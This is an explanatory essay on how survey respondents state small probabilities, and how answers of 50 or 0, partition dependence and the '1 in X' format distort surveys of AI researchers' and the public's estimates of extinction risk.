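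A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong. Clara might have a reasonable view of the odds but have misunderstood the question about the lowest value. Gouret replies that a person with a definite belief would base both answers on it, so someone whose answers conflict this much has no such belief. That seems right for most people who contradict themselves by 40 points, but not for those who misunderstood a question.

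Gouret notes that these shares are close to the 62 percent of "unsure" replies on the stock market question in the Health and Retirement Study. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the shares are minimums that depend on where the thresholds fall, while the 62 percent counts what people said about themselves, so the figures had no particular reason to match.

Of the 240 answers that Gouret's method identified as uninformative, 90 were not 50s. Most of those 90 were other multiples of 10 or 5. People with no idea evidently also give answers like 30 or 80, which don't look odd, so following up only on 50s would miss them.

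Gouret tested how much this matters with a basic idea from finance, that people who see an investment as riskier should expect a higher return from it. Among 247 respondents in the first round, perceived risk explained 11 percent of the variation in expected returns. The figure rose to 43 percent without the 42 people who gave uninformative 50s, and to over 60 percent without another 16 who gave other uninformative answers. The test isn't fully independent, because Gouret used each person's first stated probability both to classify them and to calculate their expected return. Still, the uninformative 50s seem to have hidden a pattern among people who had thought about the question.

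### What to do with the 50s

An analyst can leave answers of 50 percent alone, delete them, redistribute some of them, or try to work out which ones reflect real beliefs. An invented sample shows how much the choice matters. Twenty people answer an extinction question, and five write 1 percent, five write 5, five write 10 and five write 50. Three of the 50s are uninformative, roughly the share that the follow-ups suggest, and the other two are real beliefs. One of the people who wrote 10 also has no idea.

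| Treatment | Answers left | Mean | Median | Tail share at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 20 | 16.5 | 7.5 | 50% |
| Delete all the 50s | 15 | 5.3 | 5 | 33% |
| Redistribute three 50s | 20 | 9.8 | 5 | 40% |
| Remove only the uninformative answers | 16 | 10.6 | 5 | 38% |

The last row is correct by construction for the 16 people who have a belief. Keeping every answer makes the mean 5.9 points too high, and deleting all the 50s makes it 5.3 points too low, so deleting them is almost as inaccurate here as keeping them. Deletion is more accurate when fewer of the 50s are real beliefs. The median is the same under all three corrections.

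**Deleting the 50s** means assuming that none of them is a real belief. It also means assuming that the people who wrote 50 would otherwise have answered like everyone else, since removing them has the same effect on the percentages as distributing them among the remaining answers in proportion. The two people who do believe in a 50 percent chance are lost, and the group looks less worried than it is. Losing them matters more because few others in the sample gave answers close to 50 percent.

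**Redistribution** keeps everyone in the sample and moves only the excess 50s. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) propose two procedures for this in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*. Both estimate how many people would have said 50 if the survey had shown them a numerical scale, then spread the surplus over other answers. The team validated the procedures on some of its own earlier data and applied them to the judgements of experts in groundwater pollution and bioremediation, the use of living organisms to clean up contamination. They apparently didn't assume that experts are free of the habit.

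Suppose a similar group of twenty had used a scale and only two had chosen 50. The excess in the invented sample is then three. The simplest way to redistribute it is in proportion to the other answers, which adds one person each to the 1s, the 5s and the 10s. The third row of the table shows the result.

Redistributing the excess 50s requires guessing how many there are and which values to move them to. The first estimate has to come from outside the sample, and one based on questions about breast cancer may not suit questions about AI. The second guess may have no right answer, because people with no idea may have no hidden number to recover. In that case, redistribution repairs the shape of the results by assigning beliefs to people who have none. It also cannot identify which of the five people meant "I don't know" by 50, so it is of little use for finding out whether, say, industry researchers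 differ from academics.

**Modelling** means deciding case by case whether an answer reflects a belief. Gouret's method looks for contradictions between a person's answers, while the follow-up question asks people to explain their answer, so both need more than one answer from each person. Gouret assumes that a large conflict between two answers means the person has no belief. The follow-up relies on the assumptions that people can report their own ignorance and that only a 50 can stand for "I don't know". In the invented sample, a follow-up to the 50s would have missed the person who wrote 10. Leaving that answer in keeps the mean at 10.6 but raises the tail share from 38 to 41 percent.

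A model can also keep the uninformative answers and let each stand for any probability, as Kleinjans and van Soest do for some of the 50s in their model of rounding. If the four people with no idea in the invented sample could have any belief from 0 to 100 percent, the mean is between 8.5 and 28.5 percent and the tail share is between 30 and 50 percent. The median varies less, from 5 to 7.5 percent. The ranges for the mean and tail share are uncomfortably wide, but calculating them requires no assumption about what people with no idea would believe if they thought harder.

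### A theory of where the 50s come from

Hudomiet and Willis use answers of 50 percent as evidence about how vague people's beliefs are. They assume that a person has a range of possible probabilities in mind and reports the most plausible one if one stands out, and 50 percent otherwise.

Suppose, for example, that someone starts out regarding every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. No value stands out, so they answer 50. They then learn of *n* similar cases, of which *s* ended badly. By the standard rules for updating beliefs, the most plausible value is now *s*/*n*, the proportion of bad cases, and the average of all values, weighted by plausibility, is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three cases with no bad ending, the most plausible value is 0 but the average is 1 in 5, so this person would answer 0 while still having considerable doubt.

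In this theory, a 0 can be nearly as vague as a 50, and the two errors bias a survey's mean in opposite directions. Hudomiet and Willis tested the model on the survival answers from 2002, using the deaths the study had recorded by 2010. For unlikely events, its estimates were closer to the actual death rates than those of a model in which people report the average of their spread. It also predicted the large numbers of 0s, 50s and 100s, which the other model could not.

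Better predictions don't prove that people think this way. Hudomiet and Willis say that other models that allow for these answers might do equally well. Nobody can repeat the test for human extinction, because there are no past cases to compare with the answers.

Gouret's approach looks more promising for AI surveys, because it needs only a second answer from the same person. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, most people who answered an extinction question had also answered the question with five outcomes. A researcher might give 5 percent to "bad on balance" and 2 percent to "extremely bad", then write 50 for the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment. Even if this researcher counts disempowerment as merely bad, the two answers are 43 points apart. The question with five outcomes assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, but that should, if anything, make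 a catastrophe more likely, so it cannot easily explain the gap. If the researcher had instead given the two bad outcomes 50 percent in total, there would be less reason to doubt that the 50 was a real belief.

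## How well do people tell small probabilities apart?

A survey respondent who thinks AI will almost certainly not cause human extinction still has to pick a number. An answer of 1 percent is a thousand times as large as 0.001 percent, but both look small. Experiments on insurance and safety suggest that most people have little sense of such differences unless they get help.

### Experiments with stated odds

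In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant and tested whether their reactions depended on it. Sunstein (2002) reports in *Probability Neglect* that the average amount people would pay for insurance was the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. The average also barely differed among risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

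If the insurance covered a loss of $1 million, an insurer would break even by charging $10 when the chance of a loss was 1 in 100,000, $1 at 1 in 1 million and 10 cents at 1 in 10 million.

Each participant saw only one of these risks, which explains part of the result. A person who reads only "1 in 1 million" probably registers it as "very small", and so does a person who reads only "1 in 10 million". The psychologist Christopher Hsee calls this a problem of evaluability, meaning that people cannot easily tell whether a number is good or bad without something to compare it with. Most educated people who saw both numbers would know which risk was worse.

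Seeing several risks together helps less than one might expect. Sunstein cites a 1985 survey in which more than 40 percent of respondents would pay the same to reduce a risk of death even when its probability varied widely. In a later study, people would pay only 20 percent more to lower their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, though the benefit was three times as large.

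Payments are an imperfect measure of what people understand. Someone may know that one risk is three times another and still treat both as "low, but not zero", because the difference would never affect what they do. The experiments therefore show that small probabilities hardly influence decisions, but not that people cannot rank them.

### The comparisons people needed

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman then looked for information that would make people respond to the difference. They compared the chemical plant with other dangers, such as fatal car accidents, and concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. In particular, people needed comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale, so they could draw on their own feelings about those risks.

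Suppose someone knows that their chance of dying in a car accident this year is roughly 1 in 10,000, and has a sense of how dangerous driving is. A plant with odds of 1 in 100,000 is ten times safer than driving, and one with odds of 1 in 10 million is a thousand times safer. The comparison with driving means the person can feel the difference between two numbers that both meant "very small" before.

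Research on medical risks has had similar results. Tyszka and Sawicki (2011), in *Affective and Cognitive Factors Influencing Sensitivity to Probabilistic Information*, describe a study that compared four ways of presenting the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. People told two levels of risk apart only when they saw the risk on a scale with others, such as the risk of any chromosomal anomaly. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, comparisons also appeared to help people assess the lowest risks.

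The extinction questions in the AI Impacts survey included no such comparisons. Suitable ones would also be harder to find, since nobody has a feel for the risk of human extinction the way drivers do for the risk of a crash.

### Judging a probability and choosing under a known one

In the insurance experiments, researchers told participants the probability, and participants decided what to pay. People answering an extinction question must instead estimate an unknown probability, and they can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

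Much of the research on small probabilities concerns choices. *Exaggerated Risk* explains that, according to prospect theory, a widely used account of how people decide under risk, people choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and as if moderate and large ones were smaller. For example, someone might pay $15 to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000, although the average loss is only $10. This person would still say "1 percent" if asked how likely the loss was, so their choice is no evidence that they would overstate the probability in a survey.

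Some of the evidence on judgement comes from older studies that Tyszka and Sawicki summarise. In the 1950s, Fred Attneave asked people how often each letter occurs in English. Their estimates were highly correlated with the true frequencies, but they overestimated how often rare letters occur and underestimated how often common ones do. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found the same pattern when people estimated how many deaths various causes produce. So people can know roughly which events are rarer and still give numbers that are too close together. Tyszka and Sawicki think this tendency is probably related to the one in prospect theory.

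There is little evidence on how well people judge tiny probabilities directly. Even the rarest letters are far more common than 1 in 10 million, and the study of causes of death asked for numbers of deaths rather than probabilities. In a post on research planned after the XPT, Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute treat it as an open question whether forecasters can tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent. They propose to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about such unlikely events, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probability.

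People seem to be better at telling apart probabilities of a few percent. Tyszka and Sawicki asked 161 female students in Warsaw to imagine that they were planning to have a child and a doctor had told them the risk of a genetic disease. Each student considered risks of 1, 3, 6, 12 and 20 percent, with three-minute breaks in between, and reported how worried she would be and how much pain she would accept to avoid the disease. Both reactions differed significantly between the five levels. This is reassuring for extinction surveys, because many answers lie in that range, but the students were reacting to risks they were given, while survey respondents have to come up with a probability themselves.

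Strong emotion may make people less sensitive to probability. In an experiment that Sunstein describes, people said what they would pay to avoid a chance of either a $20 penalty or a painful electric shock. For the penalty, the median payment rose from $1 at a 1 percent chance to $18 at a 99 percent chance. Payments to avoid the shock depended far less on the probability.

Human extinction is an emotional subject, but this result again concerns choices. Tyszka and Sawicki tested whether emotion also dulls people's perception of probability. They showed some students photographs of a child with a moderate form of Down's syndrome and others photographs of a child with a severe form, and found no difference between the groups.

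### What people mean by 0

Beliefs below 1 percent require decimals on a percentage scale. Many people avoid decimals by answering 0, which can also mean that they consider the event impossible. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, tried to separate the two meanings. Participants used a visual scale from 0 to 100 percent to judge their chance of catching H1N1 influenza (swine flu) and of dying if they caught it. Anyone who answered between 0 and 1 percent then received a follow-up question with more options in that range.

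With the extra options, fewer people answered 0 and the answers below 1 percent became more varied. The revised answers predicted people's attitudes and reported behaviour better than the original ones had, which would be unlikely if people had chosen among the new options at random. Some of the people who first answered 0 must therefore have believed the probability was small but not zero. Those who still answered 0 after the follow-up are more likely to have felt invulnerable.

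The swine flu evidence is about judging a probability, so it is more relevant to extinction surveys than the insurance experiments are. But a pandemic gives people cases to think about, so they may have had clearer beliefs about swine flu than they would about extinction.

Suppose Dana, Emil and Farah all answer 0 when asked for the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction. Dana thinks it is impossible. Emil thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 but sees no point in typing 0.01. Farah thinks it is 2 percent but rounds to the nearest 5. If all three gave their exact beliefs, their average answer would rise from 0 to 0.67 percent. A survey median of 5 percent would not change, because all three answers would still be below it. Rounding small probabilities to 0 therefore hardly affects the survey's summary figures, but it makes a large disagreement about whether extinction is possible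 at all impossible to see in the answers.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey could enter decimals in an empty box, but unlike the swine flu follow-up, the survey did not prompt them to consider 0.1 or 0.01.

### Errors near zero

A person who believes the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent can understate it by at most 1 percentage point but can overstate it by up to 99. Someone who believes it is exactly 0 can only err upward. Careless or hasty answers therefore raise the average when most beliefs are low, even if nobody is inclined to exaggerate.

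Suppose 300 people all believe the chance is 1 percent. When they answer, a hundred err 3 points low, a hundred report their belief exactly and a hundred err 3 points high. The scale does not allow −2, so the first group writes 0. The answers are then 0, 1 and 4, with a mean of 1.67 percent instead of 1. If they all believed the chance was 30 percent, the same errors would give 27, 30 and 33, and the mean would still be 30.

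Rare but large mistakes matter more. If 5 percent of these people misread the question and write 99, the chance that humanity survives, the mean becomes 5.9 percent, almost six times what everyone believes. The median stays at 1 percent in both examples, so such mistakes mainly affect means.

Errors that are equally large as ratios can also raise the mean. Suppose the correct answer is 1 percent, but half of the group answers ten times too low, at 0.1 percent, and the other half ten times too high, at 10 percent. The mean answer is then 5.05 percent.

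People may also have a smallest number that comes naturally to them. A reader of Morris's post suggested that someone whose true belief is 0.000001 percent will say 0.001 percent far more often than the reverse, because people rarely think about anything rarer. This is a conjecture, but it seems plausible, and the same could happen with larger numbers. A respondent who uses only whole percentages cannot give an answer between 0 and 1 percent. If this person believes the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 and does not want to call it impossible, the lowest answer they can give is 1 percent, a hundred times higher than what they believe.

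### A pull toward the middle

Random errors near zero cannot explain all the results of the judgement studies. People tended to underestimate how often common letters appear, even though the most common letter makes up only about an eighth of English text, which left plenty of room to overestimate it. A pull toward some middle value would explain both these underestimates and the overestimates of rare letters.

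The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber connect such a pull to what they call cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether their answer is right. In their experiments, people who felt less sure gave answers that depended less on the actual probabilities and were closer to an intermediate value. They found this pattern both in choices with known odds and in judgements of probability.

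A simple way to write this down is as a weighted average:

stated probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × default

Here the default is the answer a person would give with no information, and the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, grows with their doubt. The table shows what people with various beliefs would say if the default were 50 percent and the weight were 0.1.

| Belief | Stated probability |
|---|---|
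| 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% |

The beliefs in the top three rows differ by a factor of up to a hundred, but the stated probabilities differ by less than 1 percentage point. Anyone who rounds to the nearest 5% would answer 5% in all three cases. A modest amount of doubt is therefore enough to make small probabilities indistinguishable, and no one could detect this from the survey answers.

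An uninformative fifty is the extreme case in which *w* is 1 and the belief has no influence. The formula also limits how much doubt a person who gives a low answer can have. With a default of 50, a person who answers 5 must have a weight of 0.1 or less, because a larger weight would raise the answer above 5 percent even if the belief were 0. However, a person may have a lower default for events that sound far-fetched.

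*Disentangling Risk and Uncertainty* reviews studies of choices in which people distinguished less between levels of likelihood when they had less information about them. The formula also fits the dementia study by Giustinelli and colleagues, which is closer to a survey about the future than the studies of choices are. In that study, people's first answers overstated small probabilities and understated large ones.

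In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer was 5 percent among people who had thought little about the subject and 9 percent among people who had thought a lot about it. If the pull were strong, and the two groups' beliefs were otherwise alike and low, the first group should have given the higher answers. But worried people have more reason to think about the risks of AI, so the groups' beliefs may have differed, and the comparison cannot rule out a pull.

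### Equal shares among listed outcomes

The default can depend on the form of the question. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen propose that people who are asked to divide 100 percent among a list of possibilities start with equal shares, then adjust them towards what they believe, but not far enough. The probability they give an event therefore depends on how the survey divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found a weaker bias among people who knew more about the subject, though even specialists in decision analysis showed it.

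The AI Impacts question about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence lists five outcomes, so the equal share is 20 percent each. Suppose a respondent believes an extremely bad outcome has a 1 percent chance, but gives an answer only four fifths of the way from the equal share to that belief. The table shows how the answer would depend on the number of outcomes listed, including the extremely bad one.

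| Outcomes in the list | Equal share | Answer for the extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.8% |

With five outcomes, a belief of only 1 percent produces an answer close to the survey's actual median of 5 percent. But a group whose members believed the chance was 5 percent, and adjusted fully, would give the same result, so the match does not show that the median is inflated.

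Splitting up the bad outcomes can also raise their total. The survey lists "bad on balance" and "extremely bad" separately, so together they start at 40 percent. Combined into one outcome in a list of four, they would start at 25 percent. A person who believes the total chance of a bad outcome is 10 percent, and again moves four fifths of the way from the starting figure to that belief, would answer 16 percent with five outcomes and 13 percent with four.

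Partition dependence could also help explain the gap between the mean of 9 percent for the extremely bad outcome and the means of 14 to 19 percent on the extinction questions. An extinction question has only two outcomes, so its equal share is 50 percent, compared with 20 percent for a question with five. Suppose that a fifth of respondents have no idea and give the equal share, and that the others answer 6.25 percent on average. The mean would then be 9 percent with five outcomes and 15 percent with two, and the medians could still be low.

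This agreement is weak evidence for the explanation, since it is easy to choose two assumed numbers that match two means. Someone with the individual answers could test it. If the explanation is right, about a fifth of respondents wrote 50 on the extinction questions, and a similar share put 20 percent on each of the five outcomes. If far fewer did so, the gap must have some other cause.

### When people treat a small chance as zero

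People also make the opposite error. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) reviews several examples. In laboratory experiments on insurance and warranties, many participants offered to pay nothing. Before the 1984 accident in Bhopal, chemical companies considered such a disaster so unlikely that they ignored the risk.

Sunstein reports that payments for insurance against unlikely losses tend to fall into two groups. People treat a risk below some threshold as zero and pay little or nothing, but they pay much more than the average loss would justify when the risk is above it. A slight increase in risk can therefore completely change a person's reaction if it crosses their threshold.

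Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) found in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* that fewer people refused to pay for protection when the probability was ambiguous than when it was exact, and that those willing to pay offered more. Raising the ambiguous probability by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay, and worry mattered much more than the probability they had in mind.

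These results all concern choices, and a person who pays nothing may still believe that the risk exists. Sunstein thinks an individual can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000. A government responsible for 200 million people should not ignore it, because the same risk would be expected to kill 400 of them. The swine flu study is better evidence that people also turn small probabilities into zeros when they state a belief.

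Whether people ignore a small risk depends partly on the period it covers. In one study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that risk adds up to about 1 percent. According to *High Stakes Decision Making*, people are more willing to wear seat belts when told they have a one-third chance of a serious accident over 50 years of driving than when told the tiny chance for each trip.

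The extinction questions cover either the next 100 years or an unlimited period, which makes answers of 0 less likely. A 5 percent chance over a century equals about 1 in 2,000 per year if the risk is constant. A respondent with that belief who was asked only about next year would have to write 0.05 percent, and many would probably write 0.

### When to expect each error

Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute write that people usually treat very unlikely events as if their probability were 0, but overweight them once asked to think about them. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, reports that people often neglect such events because they have never considered them, but that vivid images of a recent catastrophe lead them to overestimate the risk of another.

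People's estimates also depend on how they learned about the risk. *Large Risks with Low Probabilities* (Tyszka and Zielonka, 2020) summarises experiments in which participants either read the odds or discovered them by drawing repeated samples. Those who read the odds tended to overestimate rare events, while those who learned from experience tended to underestimate them.

One reason is that people who learn about a risk from experience often never see the rare event. Participants in the sampling experiments typically drew about 15 times, and with a 1 in 100 chance per draw, 86 percent of people would not see the event. But Tyszka and Sawicki found a similar effect when the sample was certain to include the event. Some of their students watched 100 photographs of children, in which the share with the disease exactly matched the stated risk. These students were less worried than those who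 received the same information as numbers, a chart or a description of balls in an urn.

Respondents to an extinction survey know the event only from descriptions and arguments, and they have just been asked to think about it. Both make them more likely to overstate its probability. But AI researchers have long experience of systems that did not cause a catastrophe, and some may treat that record as a sample with no bad outcomes. Their skill with numbers may also make them less likely to overstate the risk. In the COVID-19 study, people who were better with numbers perceived lower risks, particularly when the stated risks were small.

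Both errors can occur in the same survey, even among people who hold the same belief. Suppose two researchers each think the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000. One treats any chance that small as zero and answers 0%. The other feels unsure, leans slightly towards the middle of the scale and answers 5%. The survey then records a disagreement between them, although they believe the same thing.

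## Does asking for "1 in X" instead of a percentage change the answer?

A probability such as 1 in 1,000 is awkward to write as a percentage because it requires a decimal. The 1-in-X format asks people to fill in X in "a 1 in X chance", so a smaller probability only needs a larger whole number. The Forecasting Research Institute tried both formats on members of the public as part of its work on the XPT. When the same people switched from percentages to 1 in X, and also saw examples of rare events, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million.

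### The public survey

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, an online platform for finding survey participants, and asked them about the same risks that the tournament's forecasters assessed. The graduates answered in percentages. Their median was 5 percent for extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. For extinction by 2100, the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts.

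In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X | First median divided by second |
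|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With about 8 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. In the second set of medians, the chance of extinction from any cause is one fiftieth of a person's chance of dying from lightning.

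People's view of AI relative to other dangers changed much less. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes in the first survey and half of it in the second. People seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how the risks compare, but hardly any idea how probable each one is.

The medians do not show how many people changed their answers. Suppose five people first answer 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 percent. In the follow-up, the first three switch to 1 in 30 million, 1 in 20 million and 1 in 15 million, while the other two stay at 1 in 5 and 1 in 2. The median falls from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million, as in the real survey, but the mean falls only from 15.6 to 14 percent.

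### The format or the examples?

The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we cannot tell which change lowered the answers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, Karger attributes the lower answers to the examples. Karger suggests that people who give a low number often do not know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000, and that known probabilities give them something to compare with.

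Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement put more weight on the format. One argued that people usually see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages for events such as election results, whose chances mostly lie between 5 and 95 percent. On this view, "1 in 1,000" sounds like a high risk of extinction and "0.1 percent" like a low one, though they are equal. Another reader expected a list of very rare events to have a larger effect than the format.

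An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples. Researchers would randomly assign people to answer in percentages or as 1 in X, and to see the ten examples or none. The public survey covered two of the four combinations, percentages without examples and 1 in X with them. The table shows the medians that different explanations predict for the other two, on the question about extinction from any cause.

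| Explanation | Percentages with examples | 1 in X without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the format matters | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Only the examples matter | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 20 |
| Each matters equally | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Only the combination matters | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

In the third row, each change divides the median by about 870, and together they divide it by about 750,000. The last row is more plausible than it looks, because the examples might make people want to state a tiny probability and the format might make it practical to do so. Writing 1 in 15 million as a percentage would mean typing 0.0000067.

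A reader of the announcement proposed a variation in which everyone sees examples. One group would answer in percentages after seeing the chance of dying from lightning written as 0.0003 percent. The other would answer as 1 in X after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident during one's lifetime (1 in 100). If the first group gave the lower answers, the examples would matter more than the format.

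Using new participants would remove a third difference between the two surveys. In the original study, the same people answered first in percentages and later as 1 in X. Someone who sees the question again, this time below a list of rare events, may take that as a hint that their first answer was too high.

There is some direct evidence that the examples matter. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute surveyed the public again with a list that left out the rarest events, several people chose the lowest probability listed. Ending the list at 1 in 300,000 instead of 1 in 10 million would make such a person's answer 33 times higher, even if their beliefs hadn't changed.

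According to Karger, people who give such answers may be bad at judging small probabilities, or they may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, the number stands in for a phrase like "very unlikely", and using it in calculations would be a mistake.

Copying the lowest number cannot explain the whole result. If more than half of the people had copied the same lowest number for both questions, both medians would equal that number, but one median is twice the other.

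### Can "5 percent" mean "almost certainly not"?

Critics of the AI Impacts survey drew a new objection from the public survey. They argue that a percentage scale leads people to choose a number between 1 and 99. In their view, a researcher who thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely, but not impossible, writes 5 because it seems low on that scale, but might have written "1 in a million" if the survey had asked for odds.

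In the interview, Karger recalled a podcast in which journalists asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist. When they asked whether that meant zero, she said maybe 15 percent. This is one person's answer, retold from memory, but it shows that someone may offer a number well above 5 percent as a hopeful one.

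One of AI Impacts' four replies is that a person whose real guess is 0.0001 percent, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why they would enter 5.

This reply is convincing for people who use every whole number, but many people don't, as the scarcity of answers from 1 to 4 in the Health and Retirement Study shows. Someone who answers only in multiples of 5 and doesn't want to call extinction impossible can't answer below 5%, and someone who uses only multiples of 10 can't answer below 10%. How convincing the reply is therefore depends on how finely AI researchers round their answers.

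The college graduates' answers are mixed evidence. Their median of 2 percent for AI means that at least half of them wrote 2 or less, which is roughly what AI Impacts would expect from people with tiny probabilities in mind. Their median of 5 percent for all causes fits less well. The individual answers would be a better test. The reply would be much weaker if people who first wrote 5 or 10 percent later gave odds of one in many millions, but well supported if only those who had written 0, 1 or 2 percent did so.

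AI Impacts also points to the rest of the answers as evidence against reading 5 percent as less than 1 percent. Many researchers gave answers such as 10 or 50 percent, and it would be strange if these too were confused attempts to express minuscule probabilities. It would be equally strange if many researchers believed the chance was above 10 percent but hardly any believed it was around 5 percent.

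Different answers may have different explanations. Some respondents may write 50 to mean "I don't know" and others 5 to mean "almost certainly not". Researchers could also be split between those who take the danger seriously and those who dismiss it, with few in between. But in a group of more than a thousand people, it seems unlikely that nobody believes the chance is around 5 percent, so at least some of the 5s are probably sincere.

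This argument supports some of the survey's statistics better than others. Suppose every answer of 5 percent or lower really meant almost zero, and every higher answer was sincere. The median on the general question and the hundred-year question would fall from 5 percent to almost 0, because at least half of the answers were 5 percent or lower. The share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more would not change. The mean on the general question would fall from 16.2 percent by at most 2.9 points, because no more than 58.8 percent of respondents answered below 10 percent and none of their answers would fall by more than 5 points.

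AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0 and 1 may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. If a fifth of the respondents wrote 1 and meant almost 0, correcting their answers would lower the mean by only 0.2 percentage points and leave the median unchanged.

Another reply is that the effect in the public survey is extreme and surprising, and that AI Impacts knows of only one case of it. No one seems to have published a replication yet. The institute's second list of examples produced a related effect, but the researchers and participants were the same. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, said the size of the change surprised the institute too. The insurance experiments make the direction of the change less surprising, because people who react identically to two small probabilities have little reason to prefer one of them when they answer a survey.

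Finally, AI Impacts argues that if examples of rare events lastingly lowered people's estimates, people who think a lot about AI should come across such examples and radically reduce theirs. But the researchers who had thought most about the subject had a higher median estimate than those who had thought little about it.

This comparison is weak evidence, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to think about it. Thinking about AI risk also rarely involves a list like the one in the public survey. People who follow the subject mostly see other people's percentages, such as published p(doom) figures, which would tend to keep their own answers in the same range. The comparison is still some evidence against the idea that thinking seriously about AI risk is enough to make the high numbers disappear.

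### Which answer is closer to what people believe?

AI Impacts notes that even if the effect is real and common, it would still be unclear whether the lower answers are more reliable than the higher ones. People who object that 5 percent "really" means one in a million are assuming that the second number is the true belief. But someone who says 1 in 20 in one survey and 1 in 15 million in the next may not have a belief precise enough to favour either number.

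The 1-in-X format also causes its own errors. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers who compare a 1 in 500 chance with a 1 in 700 chance may think the second is larger because 700 is larger than 500. A survey respondent who makes this mistake could enter a very large X to express great concern, which would make their estimate too low, or a small X to express very little concern, which would make it too high. The medians from the public survey do not show how many people made this mistake.

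The "1 in X" format also rules out some high answers. If X has to be a whole number, respondents cannot give any probability between 1 in 2 (50 percent) and 1 in 1 (100 percent), so a person who believes the chance of extinction is 70 percent cannot say so. This hardly matters for a median near 5 percent, but it could distort a mean that depends heavily on a few very worried respondents.

Researchers can compare the formats by asking questions with known answers. Karger demonstrated one such question by asking Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, to estimate, as 1 in X, the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed that it was below 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, and Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the correct figure is about 1 in 50,000.

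The example raised the estimate here by a factor of at least 14 and brought it much closer to the truth. So including a rare event on the list does not always lower answers, as it might if people simply moved towards the last number they saw. Rodriguez had reasons to think that stings kill more people than lightning does, and could use the comparison. Respondents have much less information to use when they compare lightning with human extinction. The first guess, made in a 1-in-X format without any examples, was at least 20 times too low. This is only one guess, but it suggests that the format can produce underestimates.

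Karger also described early results from a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. The experiment had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people at that point, and Karger did not know whether the result would last. A way of asking that works for deaths from stings and lightning also might not work for extinction, because forecasters can use past deaths as a starting point for stings and lightning. Karger proposes moving to the harder questions gradually, for instance by asking how likely a random person is to die from lightning in 50 years' time, for which past data are still relevant but less so.

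### Would AI researchers' answers fall too?

As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. The employee who commented on the announcement expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed that the effect would be smaller but replied that even a much smaller effect would matter.

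The numbers support the critic. A factor of 750,000 is almost six powers of ten. If AI researchers showed only a tenth of the effect, measured in powers of ten, their answers would fall by a factor of about 3.9, and a median of 5 percent would become 1.3 percent. With half the effect, it would become about 1 in 17,000. These figures assume that everyone's answer falls by the same factor. If researchers with settled views kept their answers and only the others changed theirs, the new median would depend on the size of each group and on which side of the original median its members had started.

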